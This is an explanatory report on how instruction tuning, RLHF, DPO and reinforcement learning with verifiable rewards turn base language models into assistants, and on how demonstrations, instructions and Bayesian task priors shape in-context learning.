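# Instruction tuning, RLHF and a language model's priors: how models came to work from a description alone, and whether the training adds abilities

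## Base models, prompts and the two kinds of further training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers train one in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest, trains the network on trillions of words from web pages, books and code, and produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it is meant to turn the base model into an assistant that performs a task when someone describes it. Two kinds of post-training made this possible. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it on judgements of which of two responses is better.

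### What a base model does with an instruction

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and pretraining adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so as to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

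Here $x_t$ is the token that came next, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. A program generates text by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the network again.

When a base model receives the line "Translate this sentence into French", it continues the kind of document that would contain it. Its training objective does not reward following instructions. Such lines are common in textbooks and worksheets, where the next thing on the page is often another exercise, so the model may write another exercise instead of a translation.

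Real cases look much like this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes sample outputs from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had built two years earlier. One prompt defined the word "serendipity" and ended with a request to use it in a sentence. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Another prompt, in French, asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 returned three more story assignments, also in French. Given a recipe and a request for a shopping list, it continued the baking instructions. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so they don't show how often GPT-3 responds this way. When another prompt ended a news article with three numbered questions, GPT-3 did supply three numbered answers, presumably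 because answers often follow questions in that layout.

### Prompting with and without examples

So the way to get work out of a base model is to write a prompt whose likeliest continuation is the answer. Take the task of naming a country's capital city. A zero-shot prompt describes the task and gives no worked example:

```
Give the capital city of this country.
Kenya
```

A base model may well go on with "Uganda" and "Tanzania", as if it were in the middle of a list. A few-shot prompt puts some worked examples, or demonstrations, first:

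```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Peru: Lima
Kenya:
```

Now almost anything but "Nairobi" would break the pattern.

The terms entered this literature largely through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% few-shot. Improving at a task this way, through information in the prompt and with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

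Although Brown and colleagues used the word "learning", they left open in a footnote whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in pretraining. They also pointed out that zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard even for people. For example, someone asked only for a table of 200-metre world records has to guess which columns to include. Demonstrations therefore both identify the task and specify the form of the answer.

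### Instruction tuning, step by step

Instruction tuning starts with a collection of instructions, each paired with a target response. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on responses to about 13,000 prompts. Later collections vary widely in size. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili describe gathering more than ten million pairs and keeping fewer than 100,000.

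Software then wraps each pair in a chat template, a fixed layout in which one marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and usually a third closes each turn. The markers are typically special tokens that don't appear in ordinary text. A template can also hold settings. In Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the published recipe for a small open model, a flag in the template turns step-by-step reasoning on or off.

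The training itself uses the pretraining loss again, with one change. Only the tokens of the response count:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $y$ the response. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning.) Suppose the pair is a question about the capital of Kenya and the answer "Nairobi". The model reads the question, and the question affects its prediction, but only "Nairobi" and the marker that closes the turn add to the loss. The model thus gets practice in answering exercises and none in writing them, and it learns where to stop. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models for reasoning, gives this masking of the instruction as part of the typical recipe. Hugging Face masked the output of external tools too.

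Instruction tuning is still next-token prediction, then, on a small and peculiar corpus.

### RLHF, step by step

Imitation works less well when there is no single right response. Li and colleagues added preference training because a piece of writing rarely has one best version, but people can say which of two they prefer.

In Ouyang and colleagues' method, the instruction-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks four to nine of them. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy.

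The second step fits a reward model to these comparisons. It is a copy of a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. For each pair, with $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two rewards is therefore the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response, and the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeller prefers the first response, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

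In the third step the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and responses,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the instruction-tuned model it started as. The second term penalizes differences between the two, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that training has made ten times as probable loses $2.3\beta$ from its score. Averaged over the model's own responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

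The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labellers whose judgements weren't used in training, the models predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, but it leaves plenty of room for responses that score well without being good. The penalty also ties the trained model's probabilities to the starting model's, and the discussion of priors covers an exact formula for the optimum that shows how.

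Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the loss above with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so each update widens the margin between the preferred and the rejected response, measured against the starting model.

### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a program that checks the model's output. The most fully documented example is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), in which the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for a family of models. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code it runs tests, and for instructions with explicit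 constraints it checks each constraint.

The update compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also drop the KL penalty, which they describe as common practice, and found that training remained stable without it. This kind of reward does not use human preferences, though their final mixture also includes open-ended chat, which another language model scores between 0 and 1.

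### A current pipeline

The Olmo 3 recipe for a model that reasons at length before it answers runs as follows.

| Stage | Amount of data | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | web pages, scientific papers, code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | mathematics, code, questions and answers, some instructions and reasoning |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | long documents mixed with midtraining data |
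| Instruction tuning | about 2.3 million examples | prompts with written-out reasoning and an answer |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | a strong model's response against a weak model's |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | mathematics, code, constrained instructions, chat |

The DPO stage shows how far "preference training" has moved from human preferences, since no person compared the responses. A model with 32 billion weights wrote all the preferred ones, and a model from the same family with 0.6 billion wrote all the rejected ones. When Ettinger and colleagues used the preferred responses for more instruction tuning, a 7-billion-weight development model's benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs instead raised the average to 72.9, so the model could still learn from the contrast between responses when imitating the preferred ones no longer helped.

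The later training stages improved some scores more than others. The 32-billion-weight model scored 66.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition after instruction tuning, 70.7 after DPO, 72.5 after reinforcement learning, and 78.1 after a longer run of that last stage. On MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge, the corresponding scores were 85.3, 85.2, 85.4 and 86.4.

Other developers order the training stages differently. The models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, include Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a version of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning. Hugging Face stopped after instruction tuning and a variant of DPO.

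### Base models that have already seen instructions

Because of midtraining, listed in the table, a base model may have been trained on more than raw text. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, and says the data often include material in instruction format. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the objective is still next-token prediction. They report that including as little as 1% instruction data considerably reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later.

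In Olmo 3, instruction data make up about 6% of the midtraining tokens, and written-out reasoning about 8%. Ettinger and colleagues compared midtraining runs with both kinds of data and with neither. Including both raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. They left the chat template out of midtraining. When they included its special tokens in a trial, the base model inserted them throughout its answers, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading software could no longer read the answers.

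Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on a model with 1.9 billion weights. They continued training from one checkpoint near the end of pretraining in two runs, which differed only in that 7% of the data in one was instruction data. The run with instruction data scored 51.2 on MMLU, against 43.8 for the other, and 28.9 against 12.8 on school mathematics. It scored lower on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, with 57.8 against 63.2. The researchers treat the gains as inflated benchmark scores. The lower HellaSwag score is consistent with the model having become better at handling the format of exam questions, but the experiment cannot separate that from improvement in the knowledge and skills being tested.

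Training on instruction data before post-training has become more common and larger in scale. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that developers of leading coding models now add a midtraining stage of hundreds of billions of tokens, including many records of models using tools. *FineInstructions* (2026) converts ordinary documents into instruction–answer pairs, about 300 billion tokens of them in the larger experiment, and pretrains small models on them from the beginning. Comparing a "base" model with its tuned version may therefore understate the effect of instruction data, because the base model may already have been trained on some.

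OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published with the release of InstructGPT, described RLHF as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI argued that RLHF had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument is weaker now. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that the largest Olmo 3 model spent on its cluster, including some repeated trial runs, and the model had trained on billions of tokens of worked reasoning before post-training began. But training time does not settle whether post-training creates abilities or selects among those that pretraining has already put in place, since a long run may only make an existing ability more dependable and a short one may add something small and new.

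## How models learned to perform tasks from a description alone

In 2020, GPT-3 often performed worst when given only a description of a task. Demonstrations helped only modestly on TriviaQA, but much more on other tests. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% from a description alone, 25.3% with one demonstration and 41.5% with as many as fit in the prompt. On Natural Questions, the scores were 14.6%, 23.0% and 29.9%.

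Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on translation from Romanian into English, using BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 19.9 with only a description of the task, 38.6 with one example pair, and 39.5 with 64 pairs. One pair of sentences is not enough to teach a model Romanian, so GPT-3 could evidently translate already, but the description alone did not reliably get it to do so.

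Demonstrations helped little when the task was already to continue a text. On HellaSwag, for example, they raised the score from 78.9% to 79.3%. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores tended to grow with model size, so building larger base models seemed unlikely to close it.

### FLAN and the held-out clusters

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried to close the gap with training. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, and gathered 62 existing datasets. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in words. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They called the instruction-tuned model FLAN.

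They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment. To test FLAN on one cluster, they trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. For the natural language inference (NLI) cluster, where the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, they also left out the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task.

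Suppose researchers tune a model on five sets of labelled reviews and test it on a sixth. A higher score could mean that the model has learned to follow descriptions, or just that it has become better at sorting reviews. If the researchers instead hold the whole cluster of review tasks out of tuning, any gain from tuning must have carried over from other tasks. The model could have learned to use descriptions, but it could also have learned something simpler, such as giving one of the permitted answers and then stopping.

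Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used the template that had done best on separate development data. GPT-3 is a different base model, so comparing FLAN with untuned LaMDA-PT is a better test of tuning. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. Those tasks are phrased as finishing a sentence, and an instruction adds little when the task is already to continue the text.

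Instruction tuning raised performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but lowered it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up a small model's whole capacity.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered. They trained one variant on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse on held-out clusters. The comparison is a little unfair to the first variant, since its training included no instructions and the test did. The second variant's result is harder to blame on an unfamiliar format, because they also tested it with the kind of label it had trained on.

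### T0, Flan-PaLM and the number of tasks

A month later Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reported similar results from T0, a much smaller model with 11 billion weights, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Its training left out four types of task at once, so one model could be tested on all four, and it matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Holding out tasks from this training does not keep them out of the pretraining text. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, and pretraining on those pages directly trains question answering. They therefore checked that the held-out test data had not leaked into the pretraining text.

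T0's training prompts came from 36 contributors, who were encouraged to vary the wording. Training on more wordings per dataset raised the median score on held-out tasks. GPT-3 was more sensitive to wording. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset, the wording from GPT-3's own paper scored 58.8%, while nine other wordings had a median of 53%, about the same as guessing. GPT-3's published zero-shot scores may therefore overstate how well it worked for most users, who would not have found the best wording.

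A version of T0 with only 3 billion weights improved on held-out tasks too, so the 8-billion-weight threshold isn't a general law. Sanh and colleagues suggested this might be because they started from T5, a model pretrained mainly to fill in missing words, or because their prompts were more varied. Neither group tested these explanations separately.

Chung and colleagues (2022) at Google then scaled up the method, tuning PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights on 1,836 tasks, some with written-out reasoning, to make Flan-PaLM. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) gives the average improvement over the untuned model as 9.4%. That figure doesn't isolate the zero-shot gain, but Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) reported zero-shot and few-shot scores separately in *The Flan Collection*, a companion study of the same training data. They tuned T5 models of several sizes on between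 8 and 1,836 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores on MMLU, which was not in the training data, by about the same amount. Only the smallest model's MMLU score peaked before the full set. Scores on tasks that were in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks.

Longpre and colleagues then removed parts of the training mixture for a 3-billion-weight model:

| Training mixture | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
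| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without prompts containing demonstrations | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without turned-around tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 |

Training with demonstrations in some of the prompts helped the model work without them. Removing the turned-around tasks, in which the model writes a question for a given answer, hurt performance even more than removing the demonstrations. One plausible reason is that when the same question-and-answer pair can appear in either direction, the model can tell only from the instruction which is wanted.

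### What preference training added

FLAN and T0 were mostly good at tasks with short, checkable answers. But Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. They therefore judged models mainly by which outputs human raters preferred.

By that measure, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights beat GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a few-shot prefix meant to make it follow instructions. Two researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best prefix.

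This result compares a model that had both instruction tuning and RLHF with one that had neither. The intermediate models show what each stage contributed. Raters liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with the prefix, then the instruction-tuned model, and the RLHF models most. They preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight instruction-tuned model in 73% of comparisons. They preferred GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data to that same model in only 30% of comparisons, and GPT-3 tuned on T0's data in only 27%, which put both about level with GPT-3 plus a good prefix.

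Instruction tuning was therefore enough for models to perform tasks from a description, as FLAN and T0 had already shown without any preference training. The choice of tuning instructions strongly affected how much people liked the results, and people liked them still more after RLHF. It is less clear how much of that last improvement came from RLHF as a method, because RLHF also used more human judgement. Its reward model used rankings on 33,000 prompts, more than twice as many prompts as instruction tuning had.

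A model that people prefer is not necessarily more able. RLHF lowered scores on some reading-comprehension and translation tests, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates. But InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, even though over 96% of its training prompts were in English. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

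### Whether tuned models use the description

A gain on held-out tasks doesn't prove that a model uses the description. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models use it in natural language inference (NLI), with more than 30 templates. Some described the task correctly, some described a different task, and some contained an irrelevant sentence.

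T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, scored 78% on RTE both with a proper question and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second instruction would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% with a remark about Middle English inflections instead of a question.

Yet T0++ was also the only model Webson and Pavlick tested that did significantly better zero-shot with proper instructions than with every kind of bad instruction. The 3-billion-weight T0 showed no practical difference between proper and misleading instructions. NLI is also an easy task to guess, because there aren't many things a questioner could want from two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no". Webson and Pavlick doubt that a person would guess it so well, though they did not test people on the same prompts.

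Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, altered the task descriptions while training a T5 model with 770 million weights on hundreds of tasks. They cut the descriptions of classification tasks down to a list of permitted answers and removed the descriptions of most other tasks. Scores on unseen tasks hardly changed. In another experiment, they trained with examples whose answers were wrong. With up to 50 training instances per task, this worked about as well as training with correct examples.

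When Kung and Peng removed the description, the prompt still contained two correct examples of the task. When they corrupted examples, the prompt still contained the description. The model had another way to work out the task each time, so the experiments are better evidence that the description and examples provide overlapping information than that the model ignores either one.

After tuning on a single instance per task, the share of the model's classification answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scores 42.6%, so nearly all of that gain in accuracy could come from learning the answer format. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the additional tuning did add something beyond format.

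Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Cutting down the description at test time lowered its score on free-text tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, but on classification tasks only from 45.1 to 41.7. Alpaca evidently used the description, mostly on tasks where a list of labels couldn't replace it.

A cleaner test gives the model an instruction that conflicts with the usual task, so that no answer satisfies both. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. Among the questions each model got right under the normal instruction, they counted how often it still gave the normal answer under the conflicting one. On a school reading test, the model with 0.8 billion weights did so 95.7% of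 the time, and the one with 27 billion did so 4.2% of the time. On science questions, the rates were 79.8% and 0.5%.

So the behaviour that Webson and Pavlick found is still common in very small models, but nearly gone from the multiple-choice results at a size that is modest by current standards. On one arithmetic set, however, the 27-billion-weight model reverted to the ordinary answer more often than the 9-billion-weight model did. Results for mid-sized models also depended heavily on the exact wording. These results all come from one model family, and the multiple-choice answers are the model's first predictions, made before any reasoning.

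A model can identify the right task from its description and still miss a detailed constraint, such as a word limit. Reasoning first doesn't always help. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 14 models on IFEval, which checks requirements that a program can verify, such as length, keywords and formatting, and 13 did worse when prompted to reason step by step.

### Whether demonstrations still help

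When tuned models solve school mathematics problems, demonstrations now seem to do little except show the model how to format its answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) noticed that common grading scripts took the last number in a response as the answer, although the prompt had asked for the answer in a box. Zero-shot responses boxed their answers as asked, and the scripts marked some correct ones wrong. Demonstrations ended in the format the scripts were written to read, so they appeared to improve the mathematics.

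Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the grading, eight demonstrations gave the stronger Qwen2.5 models no real advantage, regardless of how the examples were chosen. Replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the 72-billion-parameter model. Older and weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B, still gained from demonstrations under the corrected grading.

Format may also explain part of GPT-3's original gap between performance with and without examples. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. A few examples would show the model the expected style.

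The same split between format and performance appears in models that take audio. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a single example raised one model's compliance with the required output format from 60% to 99%, while scores on the tasks mostly stayed the same.

Weaker models also gained more from demonstrations in another study. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests inferences from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Demonstrations added 29 points for Llama 2 Chat 7B and 25 for Claude 3 Haiku. They made little difference for most strong models, and Claude 3 Opus lost 7 points.

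Instruction tuning may make a model worse at using examples. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled back the effect of tuning to get models partway between base and tuned. These models did better than the fully tuned ones on few-shot versions of classic language tasks, but were somewhat worse at following instructions.

Base models have changed too. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares zero-shot and few-shot prompting for five base models on school mathematics and medical calculation, counting a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Demonstrations raised five of the ten scores and lowered the other five. They raised Qwen3-8B's score on medical calculation from 52% to 72% but lowered its score on school mathematics from 98% to 93%. A 3-billion-weight Llama model got worse at medical calculation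 and better at school mathematics. Instruction data in midtraining could explain why these models do so well without examples, but the comparison doesn't test that.

Developers began to advise against giving any demonstrations to models trained to reason at length. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview beat GPT-4 on medical questions, even when GPT-4 had carefully selected examples and other prompting aids. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. On the altered everyday scenarios of *Absurd World* (2026), a later version of R1 scored a perfect 1.00 without examples and between 0.88 and 0.98 with them.

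One reason is that models copy too much. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that had to find numbers divisible by 22 made from the digits 1 to 8. Its demonstration used the same digits for a different problem, and the model carried over the step of splitting them into two groups that each sum to 18. (If each digit appears exactly once, that split is in fact right for the new problem, so the case shows copying more clearly than it shows error.)

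Even correct and relevant examples can lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled film reviews along with an explicit instruction to classify sentiment. They then edited some of the reviews to reverse the meaning, mostly by adding a negation, and updated the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score. Qiu and colleagues propose that a model learns from the examples what kind of input to expect, as well as which answer goes with which input, so a prompt full of negations leads it to expect that apparent praise usually isn't praise.

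Some evidence supports giving reasoning models examples. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one example gave the best or nearly the best score for most sizes of R1 model on a 2024 mathematics competition, and that further examples rarely helped. It reports a 467% gain over a direct prompt for the 32-billion-weight model, so the score with the direct prompt must have been below 18%. Such a low score suggests that something was wrong with the direct prompt and that the example fixed it. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) finds that reasoning models make better use of worked solutions in the prompt than other models of similar size. A blanket rule against examples is therefore too strong, particularly when an example contains something that the description leaves out.

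## What a prior is in a language model, and how training shifts it

A description and a set of demonstrations are both evidence of which task someone wants a model to do. How much of either the model needs depends on the probability it assigned to that task beforehand. Researchers call this a prior, the term in Bayesian statistics for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence is considered.

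In arguments about post-training, "prior" can refer to two quantities. A task prior is the probability the model assigns to each task, such as translation or labelling reviews, before it processes the prompt. A response prior is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a particular prompt, such as "Nairobi" or "Uganda" after a question about Kenya. People who say that training "only reweights" what pretraining produced may mean either one, and evidence about task priors does not necessarily apply to response priors.

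### In-context learning as inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a model trained only to predict text can pick up a task from examples. They argued that predicting ordinary documents requires a similar inference. Biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that recognises this pattern predicts the later sentences better. Given two lines that pair famous people with their nationalities and a third that stops after "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the shared pattern and continue with "Polish".

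In symbols, with $t$ for the hidden task, the prediction is an average over tasks:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}, t)\, p(t \mid \text{prompt}).$$

More demonstrations concentrate $p(t \mid \text{prompt})$ on one task, and the average turns into that task's prediction.

One difficulty is that few-shot prompts don't resemble documents. A biography, for example, wouldn't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become optimal with enough examples, provided each example gives more information about the task than is lost through the unnatural transitions between examples. The proof assumes that pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that step between unseen states and emit tokens), that the model fits this text exactly, and that the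 prompt's task is one of those in the mixture. Small transformers trained on synthetic data of this kind learned in context. Larger ones learned better in context even at the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### The instruction as evidence

Xie and colleagues' prompts contain examples and no instruction. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, add one. For an instruction $i$ and $N$ demonstrations, each an input $x_n$ with its output $y_n$,

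$$p(t \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(t)\; p(i \mid t) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(x_n, y_n \mid t).$$

Here $p(t)$ is the task prior, and $p(i \mid t)$ is how likely this instruction is to accompany that task. (The input of the final question adds a similar factor, which matters little when the competing tasks share the same inputs.)

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels, so that praise is labelled "negative" and complaints "positive". Suppose also that the flipped task has a prior of 0.001 and ordinary labelling has 0.999, so the odds of the flipped task start at 1 to 999. If each demonstration is nine times as probable under the flipped task, it multiplies those odds by 9. Three demonstrations multiply them by 729, which leaves ordinary labelling slightly more probable. Four multiply them by 6,561, which makes the flipped task more probable. If tuning cuts the flipped task's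 prior to one in a million and changes nothing else, it takes seven demonstrations to make that task more probable.

| Demonstrations | Probability of flipped task, prior 0.001 | Probability of flipped task, prior 0.000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 42% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 35% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 83% |

A thousandfold cut in the prior costs only three more demonstrations, because evidence multiplies. If real models work like this, training that lowers a task's prior postpones the behaviour without removing it. (The numbers here are invented; measured results with flipped labels come later.)

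An instruction, like a demonstration, is evidence of which task is wanted. If a request for the opposite label is 1,000 times as likely to accompany the flipped task as the ordinary one, it is slightly stronger evidence than three demonstrations. Tuning could therefore make descriptions effective either by raising the prior of the tasks people ask for or by strengthening the link between instructions and tasks, so that the same words are stronger evidence. Either change could improve zero-shot scores, but only a higher prior would also affect prompts without instructions.

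A demonstration's usefulness depends on what it rules out. Tong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so the answer could be Washington or New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out capitals. (The Kenya prompt at the start of this report has the same ambiguity, but both rules give Nairobi.) In a test where models had to name a sport for each country, Qwen3-235B was 20% accurate with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60% accurate with eight that pointed to a single rule.

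The formula has a problem when pretraining never paired an instruction with the intended task. Tong and colleagues give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", using a model whose training data contains the word mainly in code, where it means "undo". If $p(i \mid t)$ is exactly zero, then under the formula no number of demonstrations can lead the model to infer the intended task. This is hard to reconcile with how models behave, since T0++ did well on inference questions even when a remark about Middle English replaced the instruction.

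To fix this, Tong and colleagues draw a line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one in the space where the network represents tokens as lists of numbers. They then extend the comparison between tasks smoothly along that line. The unfamiliar instruction now carries a fixed, finite penalty, while evidence from the demonstrations keeps growing, so the idealised predictor's error shrinks exponentially with $N$. The pretraining data don't determine the size of the penalty, so the theorem depends on the chosen extension. A real model also adds its own error.

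If every demonstration comes with a different odd instruction, the penalties add up too, and extra examples may not help. Tong and colleagues tested for this contrast by giving Qwen3-235B sums with the wrong operator. When the sign was always ×, the probabilities of the correct digits settled as demonstrations accumulated. When it varied among ×, / and −, they still fluctuated after many demonstrations. Because nobody can check whether such notation was absent from pretraining, the experiment compares consistent with inconsistent instructions but does not test the case of zero probability.

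If a model's prior on a task is zero, no prompt can raise it, but the model may still be able to do the task through steps it can already do. Tong and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on six-digit addition and then tested it on seven-digit sums. The model performed fairly steadily when given a plan built from operations it had been trained on, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by ten. When the plan included seven-digit additions, it did worse than when it answered directly. Errors add up over the steps, and because the researchers supplied the plan, the experiment doesn't show that a model would find one itself. The result does mean that a zero prior on a whole task is poor evidence that a model can't do it.

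### How tuning moves a task prior

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate task priors from a language model's behaviour. They measured how the probability of the right answer rises with the number of demonstrations, then fitted a Bayesian formula to the curve. The fit gives separate estimates of the prior and of how well the model knows each task.

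They first trained toy models on five synthetic tasks in equal proportions, then tuned them only on one favoured task. Past a certain amount of tuning data, the fitted prior jumped to the favoured task, and larger models needed more data before this happened. Small amounts of tuning changed the prior far more than they changed the model's knowledge of each task, though longer tuning reduced its knowledge of the other four. DPO disturbed that knowledge more widely and lowered the model's probabilities even for text from the favoured task.

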